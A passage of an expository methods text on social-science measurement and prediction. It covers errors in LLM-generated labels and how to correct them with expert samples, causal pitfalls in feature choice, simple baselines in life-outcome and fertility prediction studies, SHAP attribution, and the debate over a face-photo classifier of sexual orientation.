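$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{Type I} + \text{Type II} + \text{Type S}}{2}$$

Type I errors are counted as a share of the hypotheses where there is no difference, and the other two error types as shares of the hypotheses where there is a difference. Dividing the sum by two gives the two groups of hypotheses equal weight.

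| Labels from | Type I | Type II | Type S | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random guessing | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Larger models did better, but going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the risk by only 5 percentage points. Risk varied by task, from 5% for humour to over 65% for some models on ideology. It was highest for results close to the threshold of significance. High agreement among human annotators did not predict a low risk, so a task that is easy for people may not be safe to give to a model.

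Researchers can also try different models and prompts until they get the result they want. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and reversed the difference for 68.3% of those with a real one. A reader who saw only the chosen combination could not tell that it had been selected for its result.

The 31% figure has several limitations. A result counts as wrong even if the p-value moves only from 0.049 to 0.051, which hardly changes the evidence. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that did and did not contain some keyword, and researchers might never test many of those. Baumann and colleagues also treated the human labels as correct, after removing items on which annotators disagreed. And GPT-4o, the best model in the study, is now far behind the leading models.

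#### Why high accuracy is not enough

On one task, an F1 score of 0.93 came with a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) use a simulation to explain how this can happen. They generated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug made a side effect more common, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0, and had three simulated annotators label the side effects.

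| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects among patients on the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects among patients not on the drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the best estimate, because its errors were unrelated to the treatment. The other two were almost equally accurate and erred in opposite directions.

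Yang and Wang then relabelled the data from two published studies with eight models. One study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils, in which human graders' scores for social studies essays had given an effect size of 0.44. The models' scores gave effect sizes between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated most closely with the graders' scores did not give the effect size closest to 0.44. The other study had found that Russian state television tended to mention officials in connection with good economic news. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

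Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a safeguard against choosing a setup because it gives the desired result. Researchers publish their prompts, settings and analysis plan in advance and commit to using the next eligible model that a company releases, so they cannot tune the prompts to that model beforehand.

To test this, they used two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI, and the other concerned calories in food diaries. They tried 11 setups on 20 models from four companies. When a setup gave a false result with one model, the false result disappeared with the next model in 73.9% of cases for the peer reviews and 72.7% for the food diaries. In a test they had preregistered, six of seven false results disappeared with the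 new model. The method is less useful against errors that successive models share, which probably explain some of the false results that carried over.

None of these 2026 studies repeats the 37 tasks, so they do not update the 31% figure. They do show that the choice of model can still determine a result, which is a good reason to run the main analysis with several models and report all the results.

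### Correcting machine labels with a sample of expert labels

Researchers can do better than hope that a model's errors are harmless. If experts label a random sample of the same texts, the sample shows how the model errs, and a correction can remove those errors from the final estimate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. It replaces each label with an adjusted value:

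$$\tilde{Y}_i = m_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the machine label for text $i$, $Y_i$ is the expert label, and $R_i$ is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 if not. The probability that the researchers would choose the text for expert labelling is $\pi_i$. This example uses the machine label alone for $m_i$, but in the full method $m_i$ is a prediction of the expert label from the machine label and other information about the text.

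Suppose a model marks 3,000 of 10,000 posts, or 30%, as hate speech. Experts label 500 of the 10,000 posts, chosen at random, so each post's probability of being chosen, $\pi$, is 0.05. The experts agree with the model on 430 posts. Of the other 70, the model wrongly marked 60 as hate speech and missed 10 that were hate speech.

| Type of post | Machine label | Expert label | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
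| Not in the sample | 0 or 1 | None | Same as the machine label |
| In the sample, labels agree | 0 or 1 | Same | Same as the machine label |
| In the sample, wrongly marked | 1 | 0 | 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19 |
| In the sample, missed | 0 | 1 | 0 + (1 − 0)/0.05 = 20 |

A value of −19 makes sense only as part of the total. Each post in the sample stands for 20 posts in the collection, so one error in the sample implies about 20 overall. The adjusted values add up to 3,000 − (60 × 20) + (10 × 20) = 2,000, which lowers the estimated share of hate speech from 30% to 20%.

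The correction works however bad the model is. An expert labels a given text with probability $\pi$, so the average adjusted value over repeated samples is

$$\pi\left[m + \frac{Y - m}{\pi}\right] + (1 - \pi)\,m = Y$$

The machine label cancels out and the expert label remains. This requires researchers to know each text's probability of selection, $\pi$, and to give every text some chance of being selected. The probabilities can differ, so a team could sample more heavily from the posts that the model marked, as long as it divides by the right probability for each one.

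For a simple average with equal chances of selection, this is the same calculation as prediction-powered inference, the method for combining simulated and human survey answers, with full weight on the predictions. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{m-Y}^2}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.13}{500}} \approx 0.033$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the machine labels, $\sigma_{m-Y}^2$ is the variance of their errors, $N$ is the number of posts and $n$ is the number with expert labels. The result is 20%, give or take 3.3 points. The uncorrected machine labels would have given 30%, give or take 0.9 points, which is both wrong and far too confident.

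The expert labels alone would also give an estimate. If the model marked 160 of the 500 sampled posts, the experts must have marked 110, or 22%, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Adding the machine labels therefore improves precision about as much as having experts label another 110 posts.

Egami and colleagues' own tests show similarly modest gains. On a set of comments labelled for toxicity, a model that was right 57% of the time gave an estimate of the share of toxic comments that was off by 34.8 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels removed this bias, but the typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. For misinformation, where the model was right 78% of the time, the typical error was 4.3 points with the correction and 5.0 with the expert labels alone.

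The adjusted values can also serve as the outcome in a regression, where they correct for errors that are more common in one group than another. When Baumann and colleagues tested this on their hypotheses, the corrections brought false positives down to roughly the rate for human labels alone, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than an uncorrected mixture of human and machine labels did. Much of that is because margins of error that reflect the real uncertainty are wide when there are few expert labels. On average, 1,000 human labels with no machine labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Machine labels were more useful when the researchers could get only a few human ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) sets out a workflow in Python and R that includes ways to account for labelling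 error.

### Errors in the expert's definition

The correction moves an estimate towards what the experts would have said about every text. If their codebook defines the construct badly, the estimate inherits the fault. Let $Y^*$ be the label a post would get under the definition that the study needs. The average adjusted value is then

$$Y = Y^* + (Y - Y^*)$$

and nothing in the correction reduces the term in brackets.

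Suppose the study is about hostility between groups, but the codebook does not mention slurs that members of a group use among themselves. The experts label posts containing these slurs as hate speech, and such posts make up 4% of the total. If the corrected estimate is 20%, the share of posts that are hate speech in the intended sense is 16%. Using 5,000 expert labels instead of 500 would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be around 20%. A model that agreed with the experts on every post would also give 20%.

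Halterman and Keith demonstrate this with simulated data on protests. They assumed that peaceful protests slightly increase some outcome, such as votes against the government, while violent ones strongly reduce it. The researcher in their simulation wants to know the effect of peaceful protests. They applied design-based supervised learning to 1,000 expert labels and 10,000 machine labels, and repeated this 250 times. When the codebook excluded violent events, the estimates were correct on average, and more accurate machine labels made them more precise. When the codebook did not address violence, the estimates were biased however accurate the machine labels were. The size of the bias depends on the effects they chose for the simulation, but it follows from the algebra that more accurate machine labels would not remove it.

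Agreement statistics may not reveal the omission either, since experts with similar training can fill a gap in the codebook in the same way. A team that suspects a gap can have its experts relabel the sample under each plausible definition and rerun the analysis. If the finding changes, the team has to decide which definition fits its research question and also report the results under the others.

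## Choosing features and models, and comparing them with a simple baseline

Teams with labelled data usually choose features and a type of model by trying many combinations and keeping whichever scores best on cases not used in training. This is reasonable if they only want a forecast. It goes wrong when they also want to know how a feature affects the outcome, because a feature can improve predictions whether it causes the outcome, results from it or merely accompanies it.

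### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Suppose an education ministry wants to know whether training preschool teachers improves children's cognitive development. It also has data on each preschool's funding, how well its teachers interact with the children, and whether it has won a quality award. In this diagram, arrows point from causes to effects.

```
Confounder:   training <-- funding --> development
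Mediator:     training --> interaction --> development
Collider:     training --> award <-- development
```

Funding is a confounder, a common cause of training and development. Rich preschools can afford both training and better books, so in a plain comparison the effect of the books would look like an effect of the training. The ministry should compare preschools with similar funding. *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019) gives a medical example. Tumour size influences whether a patient gets chemotherapy and probably also the risk of a blood clot, so a study of whether chemotherapy causes clots has to account for tumour size.

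*Applying causal inference to inform early-childhood policy from administrative data* (2023) uses teacher-child interaction as an example of a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. If teacher training works only by improving this interaction, it will make no difference among classrooms where interaction is equally good. A model that includes interaction will therefore give training a weight near zero, and a ministry might scrap a programme that works.

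The award is a collider, meaning a common effect of staff training and children's performance. A preschool can win by training its staff or by having children who do well. Winners that didn't train their staff must have had children who did well, so among winners, training looks useless or even harmful. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a guide for physics education researchers, gives a numerical example in which the true effect is 0.20, but the estimate becomes −0.19 when the regression includes a collider. The collider's own coefficient is 0.81, so including it improves the fit while reversing the sign of the estimated effect.

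A forecaster can use all three features, as long as they are available when the forecast is due. Someone estimating the effect of training should include funding and leave out the other two. Neither the accuracy score nor the data can separate these cases. If training also affects development directly, then in a linear model with normally distributed errors all three diagrams can produce exactly the same correlations. The ministry can tell them apart because it knows how preschools work, for example that budgets come before training and awards come after it.

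This is a strong argument for the weak claim about technical fixes, although the "theory" may be no more than the order of events. The main exception is a randomised trial. If the ministry draws lots to decide which teachers get training, funding can no longer influence who gets it, so the analyst doesn't need a theory of funding. The analyst must still leave out the interaction ratings and the award.

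Colliders can also bias results without being used as features. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough to put someone in hospital. Suppose each affects 10% of people and the hospital admits nobody else. Out of 1,000 people, 90 have only the first disease, 90 have only the second and 10 have both. In the hospital's records, 10% of patients with the first disease also have the second, compared with 100% of patients without the first. The diseases look strongly negatively correlated because the dataset includes only people admitted to hospital, and admission is a common effect of both diseases.

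### What predicts a return to prison

Recidivism models predict whether someone will return to prison or be convicted again. As the discussion of data selection explained, these outcomes depend on both what people do and how police and courts respond. This affects the choice of features as well as outcome.

Two invented districts, north and south, each have 1,000 people who have left prison. In both, 20% commit another crime. Police catch half of these offenders in the north and a quarter in the south. In the north 80% of people rent their homes, and in the south 20% do. Renters and owners in the same district behave alike and face the same police.

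| | Number of people | Commit another crime | Convicted again |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 20% | 10% |
| South | 1,000 | 20% | 5% |
| Renters in both districts | 1,000 | 20% | 9% |
| Owners in both districts | 1,000 | 20% | 6% |

A model with housing as its only feature will score renters as 50% riskier than owners. The prediction will be correct on held-out data, since renters are convicted more often. But renting is only a stand-in for living where the police catch more people. If the team adds the district as a feature, the weight on renting falls to zero.

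Radford and Joseph argue that a recidivism model needs features for policing and the courts as well as for a person's tendency to offend, and that a model without them can perform well and still be badly specified. They take their account of the courts from *Normal Crimes* (Sudnow, 1965), a study of a public defender's office. Suppose the lawyers in one court routinely settle burglary charges as theft, but lawyers in another do not. "Previous burglary conviction" then means something different in each court, and a model that treats it as one feature will compare people wrongly.

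How to use these features depends on the purpose. A prison service planning how many beds it needs should use them, because it wants to know how many people will return for whatever reason. A judge who wants to know whether someone is dangerous should not count the way that person's area is policed against them. For the judge, one option is to include policing when training the model, so that its effect is not counted as an effect of renting, and then to calculate every score as if policing were the same everywhere.

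This works perfectly in the invented example only because the table gives both districts the same crime rate. Real conviction records omit crimes that police missed, so a higher conviction rate in the north could reflect more policing, more crime or both. Separating them takes outside evidence, such as surveys of victims. Radford and Joseph also do not compare recidivism models with and without such features. They argue about what the scores mean but do not show that the features would improve them.

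### Building theory into the structure of a model

Theory can also determine a model's structure. A topic model finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. Researchers have published many variants, including versions for short texts, authors and sentiment. A team could choose one by its score, but Radford and Joseph recommend the structural topic model because it lets researchers specify in advance what they expect to influence the topics.

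*Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Social Science* (2018) distinguishes two ways to include facts about a document in the model. A prevalence covariate influences how much of the document is about each topic, while a content covariate influences the words used to discuss that topic. For example, a speaker's party might affect both how often she mentions taxes and whether she says "estate tax" or "death tax".

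For prevalence, the model gives document $d$ an expected mix of topics before it considers the document's words. The share of topic $k$ is

$$\theta_{dk} = \frac{\exp(x_d\gamma_k + e_{dk})}{\sum_j \exp(x_d\gamma_j + e_{dj})}$$

where $x_d$ contains the facts about the document, $\gamma_k$ contains their weights for that topic, and $e_{dk}$ is random variation. Suppose there are two topics, doubt about climate science and everything else, and "everything else" always has a score of 0. If doubt has a score of −1 in texts from organisations without corporate funding, its typical share is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+1)$, or 27%. If funding adds 1 to the score, the share rises to 50%. As *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains, the facts about a document set only the starting point, and the words can then pull the estimate elsewhere.

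Radford and Joseph give the example of Farrell's study of polarisation over climate change. Farrell used theories about campaigns by well-funded organisations to decide what the model should include, so its output bore directly on those theories. Theory gives the researcher a reason to think funding might matter, and the data determine the size of its weight, which can turn out to be zero.

Such a structure may not change the results. *The study of short texts in digital politics* (2025) reports a test on tweets by American legislators, which counted how many of 60 topics had state-related words among their most characteristic ones. Adding each legislator's state to the model made no significant difference to this count, but it increased the time needed to fit the tweet-level model from about ten hours to four days. The test did not measure whether the model became better at estimating differences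 between states, which is the main reason to add such information. But a team that only wants a list of topics may gain nothing from the extra structure.

Radford and Joseph also cite a case where theory did raise performance. Hovy and Fornaciari started from a version of homophily in which people of similar social status use similar language. They adjusted their numerical representations of texts to reflect this, and their model's predictions improved.

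### Parsimony and the choice of baseline

Regularisation is the standard technical tool for making a model parsimonious. It penalises large or numerous weights, so the model keeps a feature only if the gain in fit outweighs the penalty. Radford and Joseph see three weaknesses in it. First, when several features are correlated, it may keep one and drop the others more or less arbitrarily, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the dropped ones are irrelevant. Second, the decision about when to stop rests on a rule of thumb. Third, it may cut 10,000 features to 1,000 when the best model needs only 50.

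They suggest starting instead with the few variables that theory identifies as most important, recording how well they predict, and then checking whether anything else improves on that. For instance, Goel and colleagues found that the popularity of the person who posts a tweet is already a very good guide to how far it will spread.

The choice of baseline determines what a model's skill means.

| Baseline | What a better score shows |
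|---|---|
| The average, or the most common outcome | The features contain some information about the outcome |
| The single feature that fits the training data best | Extra features or a more flexible model add something |
| A few variables chosen from earlier research | The model has found something that the theory left out, or uses the same variables better |

The Fragile Families Challenge made such comparisons prominent. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams built models for six outcomes, and that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark, a regression on four variables that an expert chose. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the ranking of the teams was also unstable, since redrawing the evaluation data at random changed the winner for school grades more than half the time.

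### Hundreds of outcomes from one survey

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice. They predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 for the same families, including household income and whether the child ate breakfast. They built more than 15,000 features from the surveys up to age nine. For each outcome, they combined two ways of scaling the data, ten ways of selecting up to 50 features and 17 types of model. With different settings for each type, this gave up to 15,160 models per outcome.

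The best score among thousands of models is partly luck, so the researchers divided the families into five groups, chose the best model using four of them and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had served as the test group. They also used only half of the 4,242 families and kept the rest for a final check.

The median R² was 0.03, barely better than guessing the average. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did not beat that guess. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

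The researchers measured skill as the chosen model's R² minus the R² of a regression on the single feature with the strongest linear association with the outcome. Median skill was 0.01. Among the tenth of outcomes that the models predicted best, where the median R² was 0.35, median skill was still only 0.06. The one-feature regression was among the candidate models, yet it did better than the chosen model for 31% of outcomes. With so few families, the model that looked best during selection was often not the best on new cases.

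Height was one of the exceptions, but a regression with only two features matched the chosen model. The best single feature, the child's sex, gave an R² of 0.33, and the chosen model reached 0.62, a skill of 0.29. When the researchers added a second feature by hand, the child's height compared with other children at age nine, the regression also reached 0.62.

These results are stronger evidence against complexity than for theory. A computer picked the baseline feature by its correlation with the outcome, without any knowledge of the subject. The second height feature did come from such knowledge, but of a kind that any parent has. The automated procedure treated every outcome in the same way, so a specialist might do better on a single one, but it did about as well as the Challenge's winners on the outcomes that both studies covered. Cantrell and colleagues used established methods rather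 than newer ones such as TabPFN, a model pretrained to work on many different tables of data. They also predicted six years ahead, while public agencies often need predictions only weeks or months ahead.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A survey of a few thousand families may simply be too small. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, tested this with a competition in the Netherlands. The task was to use data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. It had two parts:

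- In the survey part, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 models. They had more than 30,000 variables on health, work, relationships and values, but known outcomes for only 987 people in the training data. The organisers scored the models on 395 others.
- In the register part, 12 teams used government records on income, jobs, homes, families, neighbours and colleagues. The training data covered about 4 million people.

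The organisers also fitted simple baselines. The demographic baseline used age, sex, education, partnership status and facts about existing children. The intentions baseline used one variable, which they built from two survey questions: whether people expected to have more children, and how soon they hoped to have the next one.

| Model | F1 | Share of births it found (recall) | Share of predicted births that happened (precision) |
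|---|---|---|---|
| Best survey model | 0.76 | 66% | 91% |
| Intentions baseline, survey | 0.64 | 55% | 76% |
| Demographic baseline, survey | 0.25 | 18% | 39% |
| Best register model | 0.59 | 64% | 55% |
| Demographic baseline, register | 0.19 | 12% | 49% |

Only 38% of the survey models beat the intentions baseline, although 83% of them included questions about intentions. Most teams would have scored at least as well using intentions alone. With 30,000 variables and fewer than 1,000 people, a model could easily learn coincidences. The best model's lead was also small in absolute terms. Of about 88 people in the test group who had a child, it correctly identified roughly ten more than the baseline did, with about nine fewer false alarms.

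More advanced methods did not help. The winners in both parts used boosted decision trees, an established technique that adds up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In the register part, a fine-tuned language model and another neural network trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57. These scores may understate what current models can do, because the competition took place in 2024 and the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small.

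#### Why 0.76 and 0.59 are not comparable

It is tempting to conclude that a small survey beat the records of a whole country by 17 points. But 22% of the survey group had a child, compared with 15% of the register group, and F1 depends on the base rate. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the share of people without a birth whom the model wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

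The register model found 64% of births and wrongly flagged about 9% of the other people. At a base rate of 15%, this gives a precision of about 55% and an F1 of 0.59. At a base rate of 22%, the same error rates would give a precision of 67% and an F1 of 0.65, so both scores would rise even though the model had not improved.

The survey's high base rate came from missing data. The researchers could count people who stopped answering after reporting a birth, but they had to leave out those who stopped without reporting one, because nobody could tell whether they had gone on to have a child. People without a new child were therefore under-represented.

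Sivak and colleagues made fairer comparisons. They filled in missing outcomes from the registers, which lowered the base rate in the survey's training data to 15%, and retrained the best survey model. Its F1 on the original test group was 0.68. They then removed births from the test group until its base rate was also 15%. The F1 fell to 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.69, which includes the register model's 0.59.

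They also scored both models on the same people, the survey's test group. The survey model's average squared error was 0.09 and the register model's was 0.12, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The survey's advantage therefore seems real but much smaller than 17 points. Part of it may come from training and testing the survey model on people from the same panel.

The two sources contain partly different information, since adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 in a separate test. Training on more people of the same kind would improve the models little, because the register model's score barely rose beyond about 100,000 training cases and the survey model's score barely rose beyond about 1,000.

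### A ceiling set by chance

No model can predict births perfectly, because two couples with identical lives and plans can have different luck. Suppose each couple has a 5% chance per month of a conception that leads to a birth. To have a child within three years, they must conceive in roughly the first 27 months, and the chance of that is $1 - 0.95^{27}$, or about 75%. About a quarter of such couples will have no child in that period, and if the couples really are identical, nothing recorded beforehand could show which ones.

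Sivak and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how far this kind of luck limits the scores. It had four steps:

1. They created artificial people with the ages, partnership status and intentions of real survey respondents.
2. Everyone with a partner and a plan to have a child within three years started trying at once. Chance determined how fertile they were, when they conceived and whether the pregnancy ended in a birth. Everyone else avoided having a child, except for some people with partners whose contraception failed.
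3. They trained a model on the simulated births, using only age, partnership status and intentions. Nothing else but luck affected the outcome, so the model had all the relevant information.
4. They calculated its F1 on simulated people whom it had not seen.

The ceiling depends on the share of births that come from contraceptive failure. If the share is 1%, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it is 17%, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings are 0.86 and 0.88. The best survey model scored 0.76, so unpredictable contraceptive failures explain only part of its distance from a perfect score. Its precision, 91%, already equals that of the ceiling model. It falls short because it found only 66% of the births, while the ceiling model finds between 83% and 98%.

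The ceiling depends on what the simulation treats as luck. Some of that, such as differences in fertility, might be predictable from genetic or medical data, which would raise the ceiling. But the simulation also leaves out a lot of luck, since its people never break up, lose a job or change their minds. The researchers consider the estimate conservative, which would put the true ceiling lower and leave even less room for better models.

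### Chance, missing data or missing theory

Radford and Joseph would expect two of the results. A single variable built from two questions about fertility intentions, which theories of fertility treat as central, outperformed most of the machine learning models. The winning survey team, which also used theory to select its 86 variables, scored 0.76, compared with 0.71 for a team that used every variable from 2017 to 2020.

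Each of these results can also be interpreted differently. Asking people whether they plan to have a child hardly requires a theory, and the intentions variable has a separate category for people who are already expecting one. When the organisers removed the intentions questions from the winning model, it still scored 0.65, about the same as a model using only intentions, so the other variables contain much of the same information. The confidence intervals of the models that scored 0.76 and 0.71 overlap widely, and the teams used different software as well as different variables.

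The demographic baseline fits less well with the view that a few well-chosen variables are enough. Its variables also came from research on fertility, but the best models tripled its F1 in both parts of the competition. Some of that gap comes from the cut-off for predicting a birth. The baselines predicted one only when its probability was above 50%, which is rare when 15% of people have one, while several teams adjusted their cut-off to maximise F1. The register baseline ranked people fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79, so a lower cut-off would have found many more births, but it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

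Low scores are also ambiguous about what is missing. Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

The term $E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]$ is irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among people with identical features. The remaining term is learning error, the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true average for such people. Suppose three children gave identical survey answers and have grade averages of 2, 3 and 4. The best possible prediction for each is 3, with an average squared error of 0.67. A model that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 0.92, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

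More cases reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More features can reduce irreducible error, but they make learning harder unless the number of cases also grows. Error is "irreducible" only given the features used, so it can come from unmeasured factors as well as chance. One boy interviewed by Lundberg and colleagues had low grades because he was attending school online that term from the basement, where he played video games. A girl did better than predicted partly because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. Better data might have captured the neighbour's help, but a survey at age nine could not have recorded the boy's online schooling, which had not happened yet.

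The American and Dutch results probably have different explanations. In the American data, learning error may be large because there were only 2,121 families and thousands of features. Noise in the outcomes matters too, since Cantrell and colleagues found that scales averaging several questions were more predictable than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. In the Dutch registers, with 4 million cases, very different methods scored nearly the same, and the five best models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. That suggests the errors come from luck or missing information, such as the medical records that the organisers withheld for privacy.

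None of this shows that better theory would fill the gap. The interviews with 40 families did not produce a short list of features that the survey should have included, and Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that experts know of one. To show that a model lacked theory, a researcher would have to name a feature in advance, measure it and find that it improves predictions. Intentions come closest to passing that test. The Dutch model that used every available variable scored 0.71 with them and 0.54 without them.

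## Interpreting what a model has learned

A model that beats a well-chosen baseline has found some pattern in the data, but its score does not show what the pattern is or where it came from. Take the invented recidivism model that rated renters as 50% riskier than owners. Radford and Joseph would ask three separate questions about it:

- What did the model learn? It learned to give renters higher scores. Radford and Joseph call this interpretability.
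- Why did it learn that? More people rented in the district where the police caught more offenders. This is explainability.
- What do we now know about the world? We don't know that renters commit more crime, because in this example they don't. We might learn something about policing, but only with evidence from outside the model. This is theory-building.

Inspecting the model would show the higher scores but not the reason for them. Radford and Joseph object that researchers often use the same tool for all three questions. For example, a team might use regularisation to simplify a model and then treat the remaining features as an explanation of how society produced the data.

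Theory also helps researchers decide what to look for in a large model, which has too many parts to examine individually. Race has several dimensions, for instance, so a team that checks an image model only for skin tone could miss a bias against certain hairstyles.

### How attribution methods divide the credit

People can read some models directly, including the one Amsterdam built for welfare checks. For more complicated models, researchers often use feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. A popular method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

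SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the prediction changes when each one joins. With two features there are only two orders, so the credit for feature 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big]$$

Here $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction, $v(1)$ is the expected prediction when only feature 1 is known, and $v(1,2)$ is the prediction when both are known.

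Suppose a model uses the poverty rates of students' neighbourhoods and schools to predict their risk of dropping out. Every child in the city goes to the neighbourhood school, so the two rates are always equal. The average predicted risk is 10%. One student's rates are both 20 points above average, and her predicted risk is 20%, so SHAP divides the extra 10 points of risk between the two rates. The table shows three models whose predictions agree for every student in the city.

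| What the model adds to the average risk | Credit (neighbourhood / school), unknown rate taken from random students | Credit (neighbourhood / school), unknown rate taken from students with the same known rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the neighbourhood's excess poverty | 10 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
| Half of the school's excess poverty | 0 / 10 | 5 / 5 |
| A quarter of each | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |

The two columns of credit come from two versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in a feature treated as unknown. If the values come from random students, the credit matches the formula inside the model. But the three formulas fit the data equally well, so chance in training may determine which one a team gets. If the values come from students with the same known rate, knowing the school's rate reveals the neighbourhood's. Whichever feature is added first then gets all 10 points, so each gets 5 on average,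 and a feature the model never uses can receive half the credit.

Both calculations are correct, but neither shows whether moving a child to a richer school would reduce the risk of dropping out. Data on more students from the same city would not help. The team would need students whose schools are richer or poorer than their neighbourhoods, perhaps because the city assigned some school places by lottery. Weaker correlation between features reduces the problem but does not remove it.

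Attribution therefore helps show what a model learned. It can also reveal a possible problem, for example when a feature that should be irrelevant gets a lot of credit. It cannot show why a feature was useful or what would happen if somebody changed it.

### Sexual orientation and dating photographs

The best-known dispute over all three questions concerns photographs of faces. *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) used 35,326 photographs of nearly 8,000 men and nearly 7,000 women from public profiles on an American dating website. All were white, and half described themselves as gay and half as straight. Facial recognition software turned each face into a list of numbers, and a classifier learned to use those numbers to distinguish the gay group from the straight group.

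Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier correctly identified which man was gay 81% of the time. For women the figure was 71%. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. The results are less impressive at a realistic base rate. In *Author Note*, their reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang calculate that in a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, 47 of the 100 men with the highest scores would be gay.

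The men the classifier rated most likely to be gay had, on average, narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads. Wang and Kosinski connected this to the prenatal hormone theory, according to which exposure to male hormones in the womb influences both sexual orientation and face shape. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?*, a case study from a university course, quotes an early version of the paper, which called the results "strong support" for the theory.

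#### The rival explanation

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell propose that the classifier detected how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men wore glasses more often than straight men and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them.

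They then tried to pick the lesbian from pairs of women using only these answers. Eyeshadow alone gave 63% accuracy. Adding six more questions, including ones on hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raised accuracy to 70%, almost the same as the classifier's 71% from one photograph. Height, a physical trait that differs between the groups, gave only 51%.

They also suggest that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. The evidence for this is weaker because they inferred the camera angles from blended images of many faces.

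The survey shows that self-presentation contains enough information to match the classifier's accuracy for women. It does not show that the classifier used that information, and no similar test is reported for men, for whom the classifier was more accurate.

#### The reply and the replications

Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming differs, but argue that facial structure does too. The facial recognition software was designed to recognise the same person across photographs, so it should be mostly unaffected by things like makeup and lighting. They also removed the backgrounds. The outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women, and the classifier did about as well on Facebook photographs.

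None of this rules out self-presentation as an explanation. People also choose their Facebook photographs, and the outline of a face in a photograph changes with the camera angle. In another study that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, people identified gay men from Facebook photographs with about 58% accuracy, but only 52% when friends had posted the pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also report that the output of the same facial recognition software varies systematically with smiles and head position.

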